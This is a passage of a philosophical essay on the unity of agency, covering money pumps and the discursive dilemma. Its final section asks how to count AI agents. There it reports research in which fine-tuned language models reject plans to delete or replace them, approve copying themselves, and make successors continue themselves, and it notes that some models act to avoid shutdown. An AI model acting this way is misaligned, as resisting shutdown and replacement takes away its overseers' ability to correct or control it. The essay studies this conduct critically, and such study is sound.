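Lenman defends a similar view, which he regards as Humean. He borrows an example from G. K. Chesterton about a man who wants a blue world. The man will make slow progress if he paints one blade of grass a day, but none if he changes his favourite colour every day. Lenman says that such a changeable man is bad at living, though not necessarily at logic. A stable liking for blue also lets the man explain his choice by pointing to the colour, whereas someone with no stable likings could only report that he had wanted the thing.

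Lenman also disputes one of Korsgaard's arguments for the categorical imperative. She argues that because people choose an act together with its end, the hypothetical imperative can't settle whether the combination is worth choosing, and only a categorical one can. Lenman replies with the example of Ernest, who is having lunch at a restaurant in Sheffield. Wanting food doesn't fully explain why he is there, but he also has classes to teach before and after, he wants to know Jane better, and Jane is a vegetarian. Once we know enough of his purposes, we can see why he is eating there and why it would be silly to fly to New York for lunch. We would stop understanding him only if he turned up in New York that evening, eating a steak with someone he had said he disliked, and saw nothing odd about it. Lenman concludes that purposes which fit together and last can make an act intelligible as Ernest's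 own without a categorical imperative.

Ainslie doubts, however, that plans can survive temptation merely because people don't reconsider them. He thinks that looking away works against very short urges, such as panic, but a craving for a drug can last for hours or days, and in that time the addict is bound to think again. Bratman also mentions how a planner expects to see her present decision when the plan is over, and Ainslie takes this as a sign that people keep to their plans partly because they predict their own behaviour. His bargain supplies the motive he finds missing, because someone who breaks her policy today also loses some of her confidence in it.

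Yet the bargain needs a policy too, because Cheever can treat today's drink as a precedent for tomorrow's only if he has some view about which choices are of the same kind. He can't work out from the discount curve whether a toast at a wedding counts. Korsgaard explains better than Ainslie why he should keep a policy he made last year. He is still writing the book that the policy was meant to help him write, so he has more reason to keep it than an obligation to an earlier self.

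### The Russian nobleman

Cheever's preferences change back by the next morning, but Parfit describes a man who expects a lasting change. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and the man before her is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document.

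Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife might reasonably feel that he cannot release her from her promise. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement, but the nobleman is thinking clearly. Normally a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him, just as a general can cancel his own order even if he had told his troops to ignore any later one. The wife can regard herself as still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, the man she promised was someone else. Parfit thinks this belief would sincerely express her feelings, since it was the young man she loved and married.

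*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) objects that the two parts of the young man's scheme are inconsistent. Parfit holds that a person's promise can't bind anyone else. If the older man is a different self, the younger one has signed away an inheritance that will belong to somebody else, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Parfit might reply that people often dispose of property in ways that affect others, as when a man leaves his land to charity instead of to his sons. But that man already owns the land, and the young Russian hasn't inherited his yet.

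Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so perhaps her earlier promise no longer binds her. Marriage vows end with the death of a spouse, so if her husband's change amounts to death, she is his widow and has no power to revoke a document that requires his wife's consent. Beck doesn't expect anyone to believe this, but it is hard to argue that the young man's disappearance affects only one promise and none of the others.

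Korsgaard thinks the young man already fails as an agent, long before middle age, because he is at war with himself. In a passage from *Self-Constitution* that Garnett quotes, she says he treats his future reasons as "facts to contend with, as tools and obstacles", and mainly as obstacles, rather than as reasons. In her view, his mistake is to think of reasons as private, so that the older man's reasons for keeping the land have no force for him now. If reasons are public, he has to take the older man's into account too.

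Garnett replies that a virtuous person might have to do exactly what the nobleman does. Suppose a woman who manages her disabled brother's money learns, on good evidence, that she will gradually stop caring about other people. While she still cares about him, she may have a duty to put the money out of her future reach. She would then be plotting against her future self, and nothing about her present principles could have prevented the need for it.

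Korsgaard can distinguish the two cases by what each person thinks of the change. The woman expects to decline, while Korsgaard's nobleman expects his values to change but doesn't expect to become irrational. Garnett answers that a private reason could support the same judgement. The nobleman might believe that each nobleman ought to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This principle gives a butcher no reason to do anything, and it gives one nobleman no reason to help another's serfs. But it still applies to the nobleman at fifty, so he can regard his later refusal as a failure of reason. He can therefore judge his whole life by this principle without believing that reasons are public in Korsgaard's sense.

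Parfit's story makes Korsgaard's diagnosis doubtful for a simpler reason. The young man calls his later self corrupted, so he seems to foresee a decline, as Garnett's virtuous person does, and not just a difference in values. If he is right, he can foresee what the older man will want, judge it to be a bad reason, and guard against it without failing as an agent. Her criticism applies better to someone who never asks whether his older self might have a point. A man of twenty-five who has never run an estate may have reason to ask.

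Lenman suggests another way out. A conservative and a liberal may both admire the life of a dedicated doctor, so someone who expected to turn from one into the other could become a doctor and be content with the choice at both ages. The nobleman could look for a life he would respect both now and later, perhaps by keeping the house and some of the land and using the rest to found a hospital for the peasants. Lenman admits that there may be no life the socialist and the conservative could both accept, in which case the problem may have no solution.

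### When a change of values divides an agent and when it replaces one

For Korsgaard, whether someone stays the same person through a change depends on whether that person is responsible for it, not on how large it is. Philosophers often imagine a surgeon who alters someone's memories or character, and she thinks these stories suggest a loss of identity partly because the change comes from outside. If a coward chose an operation to make himself brave, and chose it for good reasons, he could become very different and still be the same person.

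The test works well for Derek, Lenman's example of a man who joins a neo-Nazi group as a teenager and later comes to see that its ideas are hateful nonsense. The younger Derek would despise the older one, but the older Derek changed his mind for reasons, and he is ashamed of his past because he regards it as his own. Nobody should want him to have stayed a Nazi just to have a more unified life. Lenman says that a traveller who keeps changing direction won't get far, but that one who finds he is going the wrong way should turn round.

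The nobleman is a harder case because his ideals fade gradually, without a decision on his part or a surgeon's intervention. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people changed by tragedy or trauma, and the nobleman raises much the same difficulty.

The origin of a change also can't be the whole test of whether someone remains the same agent. If a surgeon secretly made a man selfish overnight, the man might wake up knowing his wife, remembering his debts and wanting to finish the wall he was building. He might even be furious about the operation. He would have been wronged, but he would still be the same agent. Beck makes a similar point about the nobleman, who loses his socialism but keeps his memories, many of his traits and his other projects. His wife made her promise to him as a whole, not just to the socialist part.

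Bratman's theory suggests that it is more useful to ask whether the later person can take up the earlier one's plans as his own, to carry out, revise or abandon. The middle-aged nobleman does this when he asks his wife to revoke a document that he remembers signing. He claims the right to release her from a promise because she made it to him, and he could not claim that right if he regarded the young man as somebody else. His wife may reasonably grieve because she feels she has lost the man she married, but he can still be the same agent. People often say that an old friend is no longer the man they knew, yet still expect him to repay what he borrowed.

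Parfit has an example that points the same way, though he uses it for another purpose. A man of ninety, who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize, confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks he may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to the young man. Parfit may be right about punishment, but the man can confess to the injury only if he is the person who caused it.

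By this standard, one agent replaces another only when almost nothing of the earlier person's deliberation is left for the later one to work with. An example might be a woman who lost all memory of her past and cared no more about her old projects than about a stranger's, even if her tastes and temper had hardly changed. Short of that, a change of values leaves one agent, who may be more or less divided. Cheever is divided, but his morning and afternoon preferences return every day, so he can adjust each to the other. The young nobleman can bind the older man, who can at most undo what the younger one did. The young man has to work out any bargain between them alone, relying only on his guess about what the older man would accept.

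## What conflicting motives do to choice and judgment

John Cheever acted on one preference in the morning and another in the afternoon. Often, though, several motives bear on a single choice at the same time, and something has to combine them. We can't safely infer one agent from orderly choices or several agents from disorderly ones.

### Order and disorder from the same three motives

Suppose a man is choosing between three flats, A, B and C. He wants to save money, he wants quiet, and he wants to live near his work. From best to worst, the flats rank ABC on price, BCA on quiet and CAB on distance from work. Each ranking is consistent.

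A man choosing between three flats might compare them two at a time and prefer whichever one most of his motives favour. A beats B because it is cheaper and nearer, B beats C because it is cheaper and quieter, and C beats A because it is quieter and nearer. He therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a preference cycle, and whichever flat he rents, he will prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, where majority preferences can form a cycle even though every voter is consistent.

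He might instead give each flat 3 points for ranking first on a motive, 2 for second and 1 for third, and then weight the points by how much each motive matters to him.

| Flat | Saving money (weight 0.5) | Quiet (0.3) | Near work (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |

Now he prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. His motives disagree as much as before, so the order comes from how he combines them. Weights alone would not guarantee a consistent order. If they were 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2, the totals would still rank the flats A, B, C. But if he used those weights as votes and compared the flats in pairs, C would beat A by 0.52 to 0.48, and the cycle would return.

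Consistent choice therefore doesn't show that a chooser's motives agree or that he has a principle he stands behind. Some process in his brain could weigh his motives without his knowledge, and he might be dismayed to learn how little weight it gave to quiet. The woman with the job offer could be like this in case three, where the stronger desire simply moved her. Her choices would be consistent if her desires kept the same strengths.

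The man who chooses whatever most of his motives favour is following a general policy that he could state and defend. The policy meets the requirement Korsgaard derived from her argument against particularistic willing, but it still gives him circular preferences.

### Kenneth May's students

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that the paradox of voting could arise inside one person. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have cyclic preferences, and supported this with an experiment. As Moscati (2004) describes in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth, the same three rankings as the flats. The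 students saw only two partners at a time, on different occasions, and had to choose one.

Seventeen of the 62 students, about 27 per cent, chose in a cycle, all preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. May's explanation was that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria, which were intelligence, beauty and wealth. The other 45 students chose consistently, but their motives may have conflicted just as much. A student who cared more about intelligence than about beauty and wealth together would always have chosen the more intelligent partner.

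The sociologist Arnold Rose thought that most apparent cycles were due to carelessness. Moscati reports that in 1957 Rose asked 74 students to judge which was the more serious crime in every possible pair from a list of 13. Only three students avoided cycles, and the class produced 341 in total. When the students repeated the task two months later, they produced 336, but more than 90 per cent of the original cycles did not recur. Carelessness explains Rose's results well but not May's, because careless students should produce cycles in both directions about equally often, and all 17 of May's cycles went the same way.

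Another possible explanation, which matters more for the unity of agency, is that each student answered each question by a single criterion, whichever happened to be on her mind. Two of the three criteria favour x over y, so if each criterion were equally likely to come to mind, she would choose x two times in three, and likewise for the other pairs. Her chance of completing May's cycle would be 8/27, or about 30 per cent, and her chance of completing the opposite cycle only 1/27. Among 62 students, that would produce about 18 cycles in May's direction and two in the other. May found 17 in the first direction and none in the other. The number of cycles therefore fits students who followed a rule about counting criteria, but it fits almost as well with a different motive deciding each answer.

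Later researchers have had the same trouble. *Risky decision making* points out that a mixture of consistent preferences could have produced the well-known apparent cycles that Amos Tversky published in 1969, and that several recent attempts to replicate his pattern failed. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, which returned to May's subject, people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Models with transitive preferences (if someone prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C) fitted the choices better overall than models that allow cycles.

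The evidence on cyclic preferences is mixed. Suitable lotteries can produce a cycle in anyone who always chooses the one more likely to pay more. For example, take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9 pounds, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries built on this idea and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they allowed for random variation in consistent preferences. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but mostly when the options are arranged to bring them out.

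### The money pump

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that someone could exploit a person who has them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has less prestige and pays only a little more. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. The dean charges her $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

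She has only two motives here, money and prestige. They produce a cycle because she ignores small salary differences but not large ones.

She can avoid losing money if she knows what the dean is planning. Call the full, associate and assistant posts A, B and C, and suppose that she pays only at the last exchange. When she holds C and the dean offers B, she can foresee that if she accepts, she will then pay to get A back. She prefers C to having A with less money, so she refuses and keeps the assistant post, having paid nothing.

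Gustafsson answers with a pump in which the dean asks for the money first. He offers to let her keep A for a small fee, and if she pays, he makes no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is between B and paying a little to keep A, and because she prefers A to B by more than the fee, she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

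Earlier money pumps designed to work on people with foresight assumed that a person would still trust her own rationality after choosing irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) tried to design one without this assumption. In the version where the fee comes first, she accepts the first offer and the bargaining ends, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake.

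Gustafsson doesn't think she can defend herself by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. At the last step she will be holding A and will prefer C. If she keeps A anyway, she acts against her own preference, which is supposed to take account of everything she cares about. If her resolution has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, and the argument was meant to show that she should give it up. If she wants to keep to her plan for its own sake, Gustafsson asks why she should, since having made a plan doesn't in itself give her a reason to carry it out.

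These replies assume that what it is rational to do now depends only on what a person can still bring about. Bratman's planners don't accept this, since a plan settles a question for them and they don't reopen it without good cause. Gustafsson can say that a planner has good cause at the last step, because she is no longer in danger of paying the fee and C is available. The planner can answer that only someone who would refuse C at that point could have refused the fee knowing that she would keep A. So whether the pump works depends partly on whether a person's earlier decisions have any authority over her.

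The pump is weak evidence of how many agents there are. Two clerks with a shared purse, one who cared only about money and one only about prestige, would lose the same $60 if they made the same exchanges. To call the loss irrational, we have to assume that one chooser made all the exchanges and bore the cost. A chooser whose motives form a consistent ranking, like the weighted motives in the example of the flats, is safe from this pump whether or not anyone endorses the weights.

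### When neither option is better

The woman who had to choose between her father in Lisbon and her husband in Toronto didn't have cyclic preferences. She may have had no preference between the two cities without being indifferent. If she had been indifferent, a free air ticket to either city would have decided the matter, but it would be odd for a ticket to settle a choice like hers.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. The person may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Two motives can easily produce such a gap if the person has no rate at which to exchange one for the other. A person with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences. The standard theory of rational choice, which represents an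 agent as maximising a single quantity, expected utility, excludes such preferences.

A money pump can exploit these preferences too. Suppose the woman holds a free ticket to Lisbon. Someone offers to exchange it for a free ticket to Toronto, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon. He then offers to exchange the Toronto ticket for a ticket to Lisbon if she pays $50. She may accept this as well, because saving $50 isn't enough to make her prefer Toronto. She would then have paid $50 for what she had at the start.

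But her preferences don't force her to accept both offers. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the free ticket to Lisbon, so she won't accept the one with the charge, and she goes to Toronto. He shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, as long as its preferences are transitive (which rules out cycles of the kind just described), it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

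Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump, meant to force a person with incomplete preferences to pay. He admits that it would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they preferred to drop it. He sees no such requirement. Once the woman has the ticket to Toronto, the free ticket to Lisbon is gone, and he thinks that having once held it shouldn't affect her choice.

This may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley doesn't need the policy to be compulsory. He was arguing against the claim that advanced AI systems must all come to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise throw away things they value. He only has to show that an agent can adopt the policy, keep to it and lose nothing. Likewise, the woman can have two loves that she can't rank and still avoid being exploited, provided she remembers what she has already given up and takes it into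 account when she chooses. This requires a little unity in how she makes choices, but her loves don't have to agree.

### Counting rankings and counting selves

If no single ranking fits someone's choices, we might try to count the selves in her by counting the rankings needed to explain those choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how many rankings this can take. They assume we know only what a person would choose from every possible set of options. A group of rankings explains her choices if, for each set, at least one of the rankings places the option she picks above the others in that set.

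In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, but two rankings do if one applies to menus with frog's legs and the other to menus without. Amartya Sen suggested that a sensible person might choose this way because a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably cooks steak well.

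We can always explain someone's choices among n options with n − 1 rankings, however erratic she is. With n rankings, we can put each option at the top of one. To manage with one fewer, we pick an option b that she does not choose from the full set. For each other option, we write a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing, because she never chooses b from the full set. In the ranking that puts the missing option first, b is then the highest available option.

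The man who went by the majority of his motives shows how counting this way can go wrong. Suppose he takes A when all three flats are available. His choices then fit two rankings, ABC and CBA. The first explains why he takes A over B, B over C, and A from all three, and the second explains why he takes C over A. But he had three motives, and none of them ranked the flats CBA. If he had used weights and scores instead, a single ranking would have explained all his choices, though he would still have had three motives.

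A simple policy can also look like the work of many selves. For example, a guest might always take the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness. With eight slices of different sizes, explaining all her possible choices takes three rankings, and with a thousand it takes ten. Kalai and colleagues prove that the number of rankings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, rounded up. A voter who always supports the median candidate on a left–right scale needs many more, over 40 for a hundred candidates. It would be implausible to conclude that he contains 40 selves, and Kalai and colleagues themselves think it more natural to explain his choices by two opposed considerations that he always tries to balance.

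They also prove that as the number of options grows, almost every possible pattern of choice needs the full n − 1 rankings. So when two or three rankings can account for somebody's choices among many options, we learn something about how orderly those choices are. We learn much less when many rankings are needed, because adding dishes to the menu raises the maximum without changing the diner.

Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and they agree with Sen that we can't tell whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. We can't count selves that way either, whether the choices are a person's or the measured preferences of a language model. To decide whether Rovane's customs inspector was one agent or two, we had to know that he deliberated separately in each job, which a list of his choices would not have shown.

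### Three judges

Judgments can conflict in the same way as preferences. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. By law, he owes them if and only if he had a binding contract and broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
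| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent and accepts the law. But if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it finds that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that he owes nothing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The court could vote only on whether the builder owes damages. He would then owe nothing, but the court would have no common reason to give him or the next litigant, since the two judges who side with him disagree about why. Or the court could vote on the first two questions and apply the law to those answers to decide whether he owes damages. It would then have a reason, but the builder would have to pay even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't.

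Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the same problem arises outside courts and under rules other than simple majority. When questions are connected as they are here, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every member equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

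A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give something up, and in *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that it should usually give up settling each question separately. On their view, a group becomes an agent by making its judgments consistent as a whole, even if it then holds some view that most of its members reject. It could do this by fixed rules, as when the court lets its findings on the contract and the breach determine the damages. Or its members could take questions one at a time, check each vote against what the group has already decided, and reconsider either the vote or the earlier decisions when they conflict. Rovane's commitment to overall rational unity is a similar idea, though List and Pettit are more concerned with how a group can put it into practice.

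On this account, the judges don't have to agree. The second judge can still think the builder kept his contract while signing, as a member of the court, an order that he pay. Judgments that happen to be consistent aren't enough to make a group a single agent. Three judges who always agreed would never face the dilemma, but if they had no way of dealing with a conflict, their court would stay unified only until the first case that divided them. The man whose motives happen to produce a consistent ranking is in the same position if he would do nothing about a cycle when one appeared.

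Comparing the judges with a single person has the same limit as Plato's comparison of the soul with a city, because the judges are already agents. When thrift conflicts with a love of quiet, only the person who has both motives can correct the conflict, and we still need to explain how she comes to be one person who can do this.

A person may also need less correction than a group. Huck Finn's concern for Jim could guide him even though it conflicted with his judgment, but a court has no concern of its own to guide it. If it leaves a conflict between its verdicts unresolved, the court may have no view beyond three separate counts of votes.

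## Whether an AI system can be treated as one agent

We can count the three judges whether or not they form one agent, but with an AI system it is often unclear what to count. Large language models are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies turn them into assistants, and some give them tools for searching the web, writing software or sending email. The same model may run in thousands of places at once, so we have to specify what we mean by "the AI system" before asking whether it is one agent.

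### What there is to count

One candidate for the agent is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Many computers can run the same weights at once, so another candidate is the instance, a single running process together with the conversation it is handling. A third is the character that seems to be speaking. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) says that Anthropic treats its assistant Claude as a character that controls the outputs of an underlying network, which could also produce other characters. We could also count a whole family of models, including earlier versions and successors, as the agent. Or we could count everything that pursues the same goal as one agent, regardless of the machinery involved.

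These candidates give different accounts of ordinary events. Suppose a company deletes an old model after a newer version has taken over its work. If the agent was the weights, it has ended. If it was the family, it has lost one member. If it was the goal, it is unaffected as long as the new version pursues the same goal. When a user closes a conversation for good, an agent ends only if the instance was the agent.

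Korsgaard thought that a human being is usually one agent because their conflicting motives have to share one body. Instances of a model have no such constraint, so one can write to a customer to approve a refund while another writes to refuse it, and neither stops the other. They resemble the copies of Bernard Williams's person-types, which Korsgaard didn't count as one person because they don't have to lead a common life.

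In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that even a single agent built on a language model is easy to identify. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone supplies the text again. It may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a small change in wording can greatly alter the answer. Everything reaches it as text, including the description of who it is supposed to be, so an observer with only the text may be unable to tell whether two prompts reached the same agent. Developers often supply the earlier text again, but Perrier and Bennett reply that the agent's persistence then depends on whoever selects and summarises that text. A woman who relies on a diary after a brain injury is in a similar position, although she writes the diary herself, which an AI system could also do.

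### A bank account in place of a body

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem from a legal perspective. In its hypothetical example, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a cluster of small, cheap models that examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can tell which system authorised the connection, or even how many separate actors took part.

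Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need for AI systems. "Thin" identity links each action of an AI system to a human being who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identity for the same reason it punishes a murderous employee and not only his employer. The owner of an AI system can't foresee or watch everything it does, but a penalty that sets back the system's goals might change its behaviour. They add that this argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

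Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show that the penalty has to fall on the right unit. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and the law can deter them only by punishing both, as if they were one agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between AI agents must follow the structure of their goals.

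This is a good rule for deciding where a penalty should fall, but shared goals don't make one agent in every sense. Two parents might each be willing to go to prison as long as their daughter gets the stolen money. A court might have to threaten both to deter either, but they are still two people, who may disagree about how she should spend it. The rule also works only if the goals fall into coherent sets, so it is unclear how to apply it to a system that, like the gambler, has goals that defeat one another but seem to belong to a single agent.

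Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its acts would have legal effect only with a digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to a managing AI, which could grant narrower permissions to other systems. The certificate provides thin identity because it can be traced to the owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself, without officials having to find the coherent units by inspection. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would risk losing the resources for its own goal if it shared control with a system pursuing something else. Managers would therefore have an incentive to check other systems carefully before trusting them. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems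 would tend to run out of money, leaving those whose parts worked toward compatible goals.

The shared account would thus serve part of the purpose that the shared body serves in Korsgaard's argument, since systems that can spend only from one account have to settle how to spend it. But they could split the budget and decide everything else separately, which wouldn't make them one agent. The incentive also works only on a manager that already has goals and keeps them long enough to care about next year's resources, so it can't explain how the manager became one agent. Selection doesn't require such a manager, because badly organised A-corps would fail whether or not anything in them cared. But selection would favour whatever keeps a company solvent, and human companies can stay solvent for decades while their departments work against each other.

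Which unit we treat as the agent already matters in practice. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. If the agent resisting shutdown is a single instance, or a group of instances working together, preserving the weights may not make it less likely to resist.

### What a model learns to call itself

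Hao and Ho tested whether a model's choices depend on which unit it has learned to describe as itself. They took five models with public weights and trained each one further on short questions and answers about identity, using 1,200 for each of five self-descriptions, which produced 25 new versions. Some versions learned that they were their weights and would end when no copy of them remained. Others learned that they were the running process and would end with it, even if someone replayed the conversation. The rest learned that they were the model family, their goal or their preferences. Hao and Ho used a separate model to check that the training answers expressed no preference, intention or value judgement.

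The models then received written scenarios. In one, the model checks records for a company, and the operator asks it to approve a plan to replace its weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The new weights would do the job equally well. Other scenarios proposed ending the process, the family, the goal or the preferences. Here, "rejected" means only that the model's output selected the option to reject the plan. The table gives averages over the five models.

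| What the model learned to call itself | Increase in rejecting a plan to end it (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| The model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
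| Its preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No added self-description | n/a | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

After the training, average resistance fell in fourteen of the twenty cases where a plan would end something that a version had not learned to call itself, so the training did not simply make the models more resistant to change. The replacement scenarios would shut the model down and delete its weights. Versions that identified with their weights became much more likely to reject this deletion, but they usually accepted it when the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Their answers therefore seem to follow something more general than an aversion to the word "delete".

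The training also changed how often the models approved copying themselves. Before it, they approved in 15 per cent of responses, although the copy would serve no purpose. Approval rose to between 42 and 53 per cent among the versions whose self-description allowed for several copies. In another scenario, the model had to configure its own successor. Before the training, 96 per cent of choices made the successor an independent system that followed the operator. After it, the versions that identified with the family, the goal or the preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of choices.

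In an appendix, Hao and Ho link the goal version to Korsgaard's practical identity, and the two do resemble each other. Nobody trained the models to prefer any option, yet when their descriptions of themselves changed, so did the options they selected, roughly as a new parent begins to see reasons in things she used to ignore.

But the resemblance is limited. Being a doctor gives someone reasons because medicine involves particular activities, such as curing people. The goal version learned that it was its objective, whatever that might be, which gives it nothing in particular to do. Its protectiveness of its objective also rose by only 8 points, the smallest increase of the five.

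A practical identity also requires that someone value herself under the description, and choices in written scenarios can't show that a model does. Human writing is full of characters who object to being destroyed, so a model that has learned to describe a plan as its own destruction may complete the scene as such writing usually does, whether or not it values itself. No model in the experiment acted outside the conversation or gave anything up for the sake of its supposed self. Hao and Ho acknowledge that their results are stated preferences in forced choices, from a single training run for each version. One comparison is especially weak because one of the original models refused to answer most questions about itself and reached a decision about replacing its weights in only 9 of 64 responses.

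The experiment shows how easily the boundary moves. An answer that rises from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent after 1,200 short exchanges is poor evidence of a boundary that existed all along. Korsgaard could reply that identifying with something helps create unity, but separate answers don't show whether the identification would govern what a model does over time.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

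Another way to investigate whether a system holds together is to give it the same task many times. If it fails, it may fail in the same way each time or in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

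Suppose that the correct result is 1 and a system runs four times. If the result is 0 every time, the average is 0, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. The error is then 1 and the error-incoherence is 0. If the results are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the squared bias and variance are both 0.25. The error is then 0.5 and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

The measure can rise as a system improves. With results of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the error falls to 0.25, but the variance is 0.1875, so the error-incoherence is 0.75. When there is only one question and each result is either right or wrong, error-incoherence calculated this way equals the share of right answers. A high value therefore means that the system fails inconsistently when it fails, not that it is unreliable overall.

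With several tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are distributed among them. A program that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0. A program that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, safety questions and repairs to real software, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, but other versions gave similar results.

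Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting, partly because harder questions take longer. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more opportunity to notice mistakes and go back.

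As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that advanced systems will probably fail more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, and their comparison of sizes stopped at 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much more capable systems released since.

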